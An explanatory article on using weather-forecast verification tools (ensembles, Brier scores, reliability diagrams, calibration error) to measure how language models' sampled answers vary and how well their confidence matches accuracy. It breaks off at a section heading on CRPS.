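# Using weather forecast verification tools to evaluate the varying behavior of AI models

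## Weather ensembles and repeated samples from a language model

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened afterwards. Meteorologists have argued about how to do it for more than a century, and they have built tools for verifying ensembles, which are now standard in weather prediction. An ensemble is a set of differing forecasts for the same case. If 15 of an ensemble's 50 members show rain in London on Friday, the forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain.

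Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce many outcomes for one case, so the same prompt can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Each output is a sample, and a set of samples for the same prompt is, at least in form, an ensemble. Test results for language models are usually averages over many prompts, which show little about how much a model's behavior varies when a prompt is repeated. Meteorologists' tools address this kind of variation. Some of them transfer almost unchanged, while others are harder to apply because a language model differs from the atmosphere.

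### Why forecasters run ensembles

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in 1979 without estimating their uncertainty. It issued its first ensemble forecasts in 1992, according to its *Fact sheet*. The ensemble has 51 members. One, the control, starts from the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The other 50 start from slightly altered versions of that estimate, and the software makes small random changes to the model's physics as each of them runs. These alterations correspond to the two sources of error that ECMWF identifies, which are inexact knowledge of the state of the atmosphere and approximations in the model's equations. Machine learning forecasting systems have kept much of this design. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes an AI ensemble of 50 members that also start from altered initial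 conditions.

Small alterations matter because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a slight difference at the start can become a large one later. How fast it grows depends on the day. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, recalls the main objection that the ensemble's developers faced. Single forecasts are useful up to about two weeks ahead, the objection went, so the computing budget should go into making them better. Palmer's reply is that the two-week limit is itself an average. If the state of the atmosphere $X$ changes according to $\dot{X} = F[X]$, then a small error $\delta X$ grows according to

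$$\frac{d\,\delta X}{dt} = \frac{DF}{DX}\,\delta X$$

and since $F$ is nonlinear, the factor $DF/DX$ depends on $X$. On some days errors stay small for a week or more, and on others they explode within hours.

Palmer's example of an explosive case is the storm that hit southern England in October 1987. Forecasters missed it, and the next morning the BBC presenter Michael Buerk told the weatherman Ian McCaskill that "you chaps were a fat lot of good last night". A few failures like this can make users doubt the many good forecasts too. Palmer also argues that a more detailed model would not prevent such failures and might make them worse, because it would reproduce the instability better.

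One alternative was to keep the single forecast and attach an estimate of its likely error, but Palmer thought this had limited value. People who are told that a forecast of a fairly calm day might be badly wrong still don't know to prepare for hurricane-force gusts, whereas an ensemble can include members in which the storm happens. ECMWF (2013) reports that 9.5 days before Superstorm Sandy made landfall in the United States in 2012, the ensemble gave a 25% chance of a severe wind storm in the northeast of the country. Sandy did not form until two days later. Averaging the members into one forecast would have weakened that signal, because averaging reduces the typical error by smoothing out the extremes.

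### Judging a probability

Sandy arrived, but that does not show that 25% was the right probability. *Ensemble Verification I* (Leutbecher, 2024), an ECMWF training course, includes a quiz on this problem. An ensemble gave a 10% chance of rain, and it rained. Students are asked whether this was a good forecast and can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The defensible answer is "I don't know", because the forecast is a distribution over outcomes and a single outcome does not reveal the right distribution. One day can refute a forecast only if it was exactly 0% or 100%.

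The standard remedy, given in the World Meteorological Organization's guide to methods, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, is to check a set of forecasts together, coding each observation as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, and three forecasters give the chance of rain each day. The steady forecaster always gives 30%. The graded forecaster can tell wetter days from drier ones, and gives 60% on 40 days and 10% on the other 60. The categorical forecaster sorts the days the same way but gives 100% and 0%. It rains on 24 of the 40 wetter days and 6 of the 60 drier ones.

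| Forecaster | Forecast on the 40 wetter days (rain on 24) | Forecast on the 60 drier days (rain on 6) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Graded | 60% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Categorical | 100% | 0% | 0.22 |

Calibration, which meteorologists often call reliability, is agreement between forecast probabilities and the frequencies with which events occur. The steady and graded forecasters are both calibrated, since rain follows 30% of the steady forecaster's 30% forecasts and 60% of the graded forecaster's 60% forecasts. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) gives an equivalent test for ensembles, that nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from the forecast.

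Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast distribution is. The categorical forecaster is the sharpest of the three but is badly calibrated. This is possible because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the observations. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. They wanted both because passing a calibration check doesn't make a forecast informative. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, they compared an ideal forecaster, who knew the current state of the weather, with one who issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both passed the usual check of calibration, but the ideal forecaster's distributions were much more informative.

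The last column of the table combines the two qualities in one number. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities $p_k$ and the outcomes $o_k$, coded 0 or 1:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k - o_k)^2$$

A lower score is better. Leutbecher splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating cases in which the event occurs at different frequencies, plus the variance of the event. For the town's rain, that variance is 0.21. The graded forecaster gets a credit of 0.06 and no penalty. The categorical forecaster gets the same credit but a penalty of 0.07, and so scores slightly worse than someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day.

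The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the distribution that he or she believes. The proof is short. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is $q$ but reports $p$ expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add the word "strictly" for rules like this one, where no other report does equally well. Plenty of reasonable-looking scores lack the property. If the score were the plain absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of rain would expect 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%. The score would then push the forecaster into ruling out rain.

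Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had this kind of gaming in mind. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complains of forecasters who study the scoring system when they should be studying the weather. His own example has ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. (Brier summed the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice what the formula above gives.)

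The choice of score matters even more when developers train a system on it. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that AI weather models trained on some scores produce forecasts that are too smooth, while models trained on others predict too much rain.

### Where a language model's variation comes from

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws.

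Temperature is a setting that changes these probabilities before each draw. If the model assigns token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has a 75% chance of picking a token that leads to the right answer and a 25% chance of picking one that leads to a wrong answer. The chance of a wrong answer falls to 10% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 37% at temperature 2, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Two related settings, top_k and top_p, restrict sampling to the most probable tokens.

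At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make every sample identical but often doesn't. In a 2025 experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 samples matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

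The cause was other users' traffic. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally this is enough to change which token scores highest. The resemblance to the weather is fairly close, since a rounding error can change the rest of the text. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26.

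Developers can make random sampling repeatable too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, with each request. The software runs about 34% slower on average in this mode. A seed helps developers find bugs, but it only determines which sample the user sees. If a model answers a question wrongly in a quarter of its samples, it will still do so across different seeds, but a user who fixes the seed will see the same answer every time.

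An evaluator therefore always tests a model together with its prompt, its settings and the software around it, and suppliers change these between versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives "medium" as the model's default effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. The default for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, was "high". Someone who ran the same test code on both without setting the effort would be comparing them at different effort levels. Safety classifiers can also decline a request, and if the developer has arranged for another model to answer it, the sample comes from a model that the evaluator may not have meant to test.

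An evaluator also cannot always hold the temperature fixed. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top_p and top_k as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 still mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set them. A failure rate is hard to interpret and harder to reproduce when it is reported without the model version and settings.

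A deeper difference is that forecasters choose changes to the starting conditions to represent real uncertainty about the atmosphere, while temperature has no such connection to what the language model has learned. Raising or lowering the temperature changes the spread of the samples, meaning how much they differ from one another, but doesn't change the correct answer. Developers therefore need to test whether the spread matches the errors. Meteorologists struggle with this even though they design their ensembles for it. Palmer writes that underdispersion, or too little spread for the size of the errors, has been a problem in ensemble forecasting from the start.

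### Three uses of the comparison

The comparison with weather can mean three different things, depending on who or what is doing the forecasting.

| Use | Forecast | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Samples as an ensemble | The share of samples that give a certain answer, or the distribution of numbers across samples | The correct answer, or a real person's response to the same question |
| A probability that the model states | A number in the model's output, such as "80% sure" | Whether the claim is true or the event happens |
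| An evaluator's forecast of the model | An estimate of how often the model will misbehave | What the model does in later samples, according to a judge |

A hundred samples for one question count as only one forecast, because there is one correct answer to check them against. An evaluator therefore needs many questions to find out whether answers that appear in 70% of samples are right 70% of the time. Reliability diagrams plot how often answers are right against how often they appear in the samples. For numerical answers, evaluators can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is similar to the Brier score. Rank histograms show whether a real person's responses fall among the samples as another sample would.

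A probability that the model states is a separate forecast from the one its samples provide, and the two can differ. A model might write that it is 90% sure every time and still give different answers in half of its samples. The stated probability can also change from one sample to the next, so an evaluator has to decide whether to score each one separately or average them first.

In the remaining use, the evaluator forecasts the model's behavior as a meteorologist forecasts the weather. In the framework of Gneiting and colleagues, each occasion has a true probability distribution, but the forecaster sees only one draw from it, so the distribution stays hypothetical. A meteorologist can't rerun the night of the 1987 storm to estimate it. But an evaluator can send a model the same prompt 1,000 times and estimate its failure probability, the chance that one sample for that prompt breaks the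 rule being tested, to within about three percentage points. The main difficulty is then error by the judge, the person or model that labels each output as acceptable or not. According to WMO, meteorologists usually ignore errors in their observations, which is reasonable when those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. That condition generally holds for a thermometer but may not hold for a judge of harmful text.

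### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models each take a test of 100 prompts. Model A always answers the same 90 correctly and always fails the other 10. Model B answers each prompt correctly with probability 0.9, independently each time. Both average 90%, and a single run of the test cannot distinguish them because B's score will usually be within a few points of A's.

On a second run, A fails the same 10 prompts again. B fails only about one prompt on both runs, and about 18 of its results change between them. The chance that B gets a given prompt right ten times in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so over ten runs B fails at least once on about 65 of the 100 prompts, while A still fails on 10.

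| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in ten repeats | 10 | about 65 |
| Prompts with ten failures in ten repeats | 10 | almost certainly 0 |

Which model is better depends on how it will be used. Taking the most common of ten answers would remove nearly all of B's errors and none of A's. But if a single failure does lasting damage and users send each prompt many times, B is dangerous on every prompt. A is safe on 90 of them, and its owner can block the other 10.

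The same contrast appears in the evaluator's Brier score. An evaluator who forecasts a 90% chance of success on every prompt is calibrated for both models, with an expected score of 0.09 for each. The evaluator can bring the score for A down to zero on the next run by noting which prompts failed, but studying the prompts won't improve the expected score for B. WMO warns that pooling cases that differ from one another can hide large variations in performance in this way. Looking at subgroups separately avoids the problem, and for a language model that can mean looking at each prompt separately.

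Real models presumably fall somewhere between A and B, with a different failure probability for each prompt. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of that probability. A prompt with a 1% failure probability will still produce ten correct answers out of ten about 90% of the time.

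## Sampled answers to factual and mathematical questions

If a language model answers a trivia question 50 times and 35 of the samples agree, the ensemble implies a forecast that the most common answer has a 70% chance of being right. Such forecasts are easiest to test on questions with known answers, because an evaluator can collect thousands of these questions and the observation is just whether the answer was right. The reliability diagram and the Brier score then apply almost unchanged. It is harder to turn the 50 free-text answers into a forecast.

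### Building a reliability diagram

An evaluator sorts the questions into bins by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Most diagrams also show how many questions each bin holds, because small bins are noisy. At 70% confidence, chance alone typically moves the plotted share by about 13 percentage points in a bin of 12 questions, compared with about 1.4 in a bin of 1,000.

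Suppose that an evaluator draws ten samples for each of 100 questions, and that the commonest answer's share is always 40%, 70% or 100%.

| Share of samples giving the commonest answer | Questions | Commonest answer is right | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The model is calibrated at 40%, but its curve falls 10 percentage points below the diagonal at 70% and 20 below at 100%, so it is most overconfident when all its samples agree. On 50 questions it gives the same answer in all ten samples, and 10 of those answers are wrong.

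These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.223. Meteorologists split the score into terms called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which are the penalty, the credit and the variance that Leutbecher's course describes. If group $k$ has $n_k$ questions, a confidence of $f_k$ and an observed frequency of $\bar{o}_k$, and $\bar{o}$ is the frequency over all $N$ questions, then

$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

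A high "reliability" is bad here, because the term measures miscalibration. In the example, reliability is 0.023, resolution is 0.024 and uncertainty is 0.224. Someone who ignored the samples and forecast 66% for every question would score 0.224, so miscalibration has cancelled nearly all the benefit of the information in the samples.

The confidences still contain that information. If the evaluator reads 70% as 60% and 100% as 80%, the reliability term disappears and the score falls to 0.200. The evaluator would need new questions to test this correction. Low resolution is harder to fix. If the model's sampled answers agreed equally often on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, relabeling its confidences would not separate the two groups.

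AI researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, define it as

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. In the example it is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.13$. ECE gives no credit for resolution. The person who forecasts 66% for every question gets a perfect ECE of zero, so the number means little without an accuracy or a Brier score beside it.

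ECE also depends on where the bin edges are. Suppose a model is right 82% of the time when its confidence is 72%, and right 68% of the time when its confidence is 78%, with equally many questions at each confidence level. A single bin from 70% to 80% has an average confidence and accuracy of 75%, so it shows no error, whereas bins half as wide show an error of 10 points. Smoothed calibration error replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, so a question's contribution doesn't depend on which side of a bin edge it falls. The evaluator still has to choose how wide a range of confidences counts as nearby.

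### Forecasts of real events

The closest existing use of these scores on language models is in forecasting real events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that releases 1,000 questions about the future every two weeks, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets. Software generates the others from data series, for example asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The benchmark uses the Brier score, on which a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The leaderboard now shows a version adjusted for question difficulty. On this scale, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

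In 2024, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best language models. The gap has since closed or nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of the hypothesis that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was only as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were around 0.15. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

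A separate tournament had a similar result with new human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the Metaculus platform beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the professionals, so a larger ensemble is not necessarily better.

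ForecastBench scores probabilities that the systems state, while the 70% in the trivia example came from counting samples. Its observations can also take months or years to arrive. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores a system against the previous day's crowd forecast, so the "observation" is itself a forecast. A system's leaderboard rank doesn't show whether it lost points because it was miscalibrated or because it could not tell likely events from unlikely ones.

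### Fifty samples per question

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the commonest answer's share of the samples is a calibrated forecast. The researchers, who work at Apple, used four sets of questions with open-ended answers: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). Each question went through the same steps:

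1. They put five worked examples before the question. The examples showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning that leads to an answer.
2. They drew 50 samples at temperature 1.
3. They grouped the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same answer.
4. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the confidence, and checked whether that group matched the reference answer.

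They did this for up to 10,000 questions per set, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In all, they ran more than 650 evaluations, each with its own reliability diagram.

The results depended mainly on how developers had trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in existing text. An instruct model, such as a chatbot, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, often by rewarding the kinds of response people prefer.

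| | Word, phrase or full sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

The effects in the base version of Qwen3-8B were typical in size. On the harder mathematics, its smoothed calibration error was 0.03 or less for both direct answer styles but about 0.20 with a chain of thought.

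For base models that answered directly, neither size nor accuracy made much difference to calibration. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as models many times larger. A weak model can be calibrated if its samples scatter widely on the questions it gets wrong. For example, a model that gets 10% of questions right is calibrated if its most common answer typically makes up 10% of its samples.

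To see which part of the later training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate good responses, and a version then also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. Imitation alone did little harm, but the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result fits the researchers' proposed explanation.

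### When a weak plurality is nearly always right

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned, although researchers more often complain of overconfidence. This happened because the confidence and the accuracy refer to slightly different things.

Suppose that 20 of 50 samples give the right answer to a word problem, and the other 30 contain various arithmetic errors, so that no wrong answer appears more than five times. The right answer is the most common, with a share of 40%. If every question goes this way, the model's most common answer has 100% accuracy but only 40% confidence. Its Brier score is $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get with a confidence of 50% on every question.

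In this example, 40% is a good forecast of whether the next sample will be right, but a bad forecast of whether the most common answer is right, because voting removes scattered errors. An evaluator therefore needs to decide which event the forecast is about. A user who sees one sample cares about the accuracy of single samples, while a developer whose system takes a vote cares about the accuracy of the vote. Weather forecasters mostly avoid this problem because they don't take a vote that would turn a 30% chance of rain into a confident forecast of a dry day.

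Nakkiran and colleagues found this underconfidence on grade-school problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but its share was well below 100%. It is fairly harmless for a developer who picks answers by vote, and relabeling would correct much of it. Overconfidence is more dangerous because a high share is then no longer a reason to trust the answer.

### Why a base model might be calibrated

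Developers train a base model to minimize its loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so it isn't surprising that base models have well-calibrated probabilities for the next token. But the training doesn't group answers that have the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so calibration over meanings needs a further explanation.

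Nakkiran and colleagues start from a result that they prove. Take all the questions on which the commonest answer has a probability of $c$, and suppose that it is right on a fraction $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every text that expresses that answer by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The average loss on these questions changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

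The slope of this function at $\tau=0$ is $c-a$, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive $\tau$ lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. When $c=a$, no adjustment lowers the loss. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best adjustment lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss. This result holds for any way of grouping the answers.

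The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. The theorem would explain the experiments if training removed all such opportunities to lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training removes the ones that are easy to learn, since it would be strange for easy improvements to remain after months of training. Earlier theoretical work supports a related claim under idealized conditions, but nobody has proved this for actual language models.

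The researchers' argument also requires the adjustment to be easy to learn, which is not obvious. A language model writes one token at a time, so making Paris a less likely answer may require changing the probability of the first word, and to do that the model needs some internal estimate of what its answer will be. The researchers prove that a small additional circuit can make the adjustment if such estimates are available throughout the answer, but they don't prove that training will find that circuit.

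The account does explain the exceptions. With a chain of thought, the model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem, so the adjustment is no longer easy. Preference training doesn't use a proper scoring rule on the text, so the theory no longer gives a reason to expect calibration, although it doesn't rule it out. Imitation training does use a proper scoring rule, which fits the Mistral comparison.

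Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the idea more directly. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those parameters to produce the original model's distribution of final answers straight from the question. On grade-school problems, across 15 combinations of model and answer style, the original model tended to be better calibrated when this distribution was easier to learn. The test needs no answer key because it measures only whether a model can predict its own answers. Fifteen points from one model family and one set of questions are fairly thin evidence, and a correlation cannot establish the mechanism, but the results matched the theory's prediction, which could have turned out wrong.

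The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. The researchers expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that matches the distribution of human text would confidently repeat those misconceptions.

### Deciding which answers are the same

In these experiments, the forecast is the model's confidence in its most common answer, which depends on how the samples are grouped. Suppose that 20 of 50 sampled answers are "Seattle", 15 are "Seattle, WA" and 15 are "Tacoma". Grouping by exact text gives "Seattle" a confidence of 40%, while grouping by meaning gives it 70%. If the reference answer is "Seattle, WA", comparing by exact text also marks "Seattle" wrong.

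For short mathematical answers and chains of thought, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answer with simple rules and compared the results. For trivia and factual questions, they used another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. When answers were full sentences, this model first shortened them, with instructions to keep only the most precise part of a location. Equivalence can be hard to judge when answers differ in precision. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, for example, Qwen3 gave two birthplaces for Richard Feynman, "Queens, New York" and "New York City". Both are correct, and whether they count as the same answer depends on how strict the judge is.

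The theorem applies to any grouping, but it doesn't follow that a model should be calibrated under every grouping. A model may be calibrated over cities and miscalibrated over countries because it can predict one distribution more easily than the other. Two evaluators can therefore draw different reliability diagrams from the same samples without either making a mistake. If they publish their grouping rules, their results can at least be compared.

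The researchers also chose to fix the smoothing width at 0.05, which makes their figures roughly comparable with an ECE that uses bins five percentage points wide. At this width, a smoothed error of 0.02 guarantees, roughly, that the confidences are within 0.07 of a perfectly calibrated set. That is reassuring, but too loose for someone who needs to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

### Small ensembles look too confident

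The commonest answer's share is biased upward, because the evaluator picks the winner after seeing the votes. Consider a model with two equally likely answers to a question. The true share of each is 50%. If the evaluator draws two samples, they either match, giving a top share of 100%, or differ, giving 50%, so the average is 75%. For any even number of samples $K$ the expected top share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{K+1}}\binom{K}{K/2}$$

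| Samples | Expected top share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 56% |
| 100 | 54% |

The excess shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{2\pi K}$, so getting it below one percentage point takes about 1,600 samples. If the two answers are each right half the time, a perfectly calibrated model looks 12 points overconfident with 10 samples and 6 points overconfident with 50. The bias nearly vanishes when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if the true share is 90%, the sampled share averages very close to 90% even with 10 samples.

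The bias would make base models look overconfident, so it does not undermine the finding that they are well calibrated. It matters more when comparing experiments, because someone who repeated the tests with 10 samples to save money could find overconfidence caused by the method.

One remedy is to fix an answer first and count agreement only among the other samples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this, estimating an answer's share as

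$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}B^{(j)}$$

where $B^{(j)}$ is 1 if another sample agrees with the fixed answer and 0 if not. In the case of the two equally likely answers, the expected value is 50% however few samples the evaluator draws. Over 36 combinations of models and datasets, this kind of agreement tracked accuracy. The method measures confidence in one particular sample, though, so an evaluator who wants to know about the winner of a vote needs something else. One option is to pick the winner using half of the samples and measure its share in the other half.

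### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on the strongest models of 2026. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the part about base models, because companies rarely release the base versions of their best models. Several experiments from 2026 do test parts of the original.

The closest study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected. The participants drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025). The questions came from the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The results on GPQA were poor.

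| Model | Average share of commonest answer | Commonest answer is right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 52% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 |

All of these Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers and had the worst calibration. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. A system that automatically accepted answers with that much agreement would have been wrong about half the time.

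Even so, higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every combination of model and question set that Ding tested. As in the made-up example with 100 questions, the confidences would need relabeling before anyone used them as probabilities. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was too weak for relabeling to help much.

Participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding ran a smaller test with known versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent with each other than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% agreement against 82%), and both models were right on 48% of the questions. In an exploratory check of three Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.7, the most capable model was also overconfident.

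Chain of thought improved calibration for GPT-4.1 mini but harmed it in the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. These findings are compatible because the theory implies only that reasoning removes a reason to expect calibration, and GPT-4.1 mini, as an instruct model, was already miscalibrated. Reasoning made it more accurate while the agreement among its sampled answers stayed about the same, which narrowed the gap between agreement and accuracy.

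On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree on a letter without agreeing on its content. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, points out that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the original agreement apparently came from a preference for certain positions in the list, a problem that open-ended questions avoid.

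Althoubi's own experiment bears on why a weak plurality is usually right. Voting works when wrong answers are scattered, so Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of them match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Users can switch reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing the parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons, across five problem sets and two model sizes. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The increase remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, so it did not occur only because reasoning left harder problems unsolved.

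Reasoning thus makes a weak plurality less trustworthy. But reasoning models also make fewer errors. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of about 2.7. On the 500 mathematics problems, the two effects roughly canceled, and a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

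The contrast between base and instruct models also holds when confidence is measured from answer probabilities instead of samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities that six pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families assigned to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised ECE by 13.1. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to ECE. For Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model, ECE rose from 0.04 in the base version to 0.14 in the version users would chat with.

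### Asking the model for a probability

Drawing 50 samples takes roughly 50 times as much computation as drawing one, so developers have a reason to ask the model how confident it is instead. Across the question sets in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers. They were overconfident on some tasks, such as logical reasoning, and underconfident on others, such as easy science questions. Non-reasoning models also rounded much as people do, giving a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, so their forecasts were coarse.

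Stated confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer as either the model's own earlier message or the user's, and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage. Models reported about 18 percentage points more confidence on average when the answer appeared to be their own. Presenting it as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

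Ding compared the confidence implied by GPT-4.1 mini's sampled answers with the percentages the model stated on 50 GPQA questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.30 for the sampled answers and 0.32 for the stated percentages, although the model gave a usable percentage on only 39 questions. The sample is too small to show which is better.

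## Numerical estimates scored with CRPS

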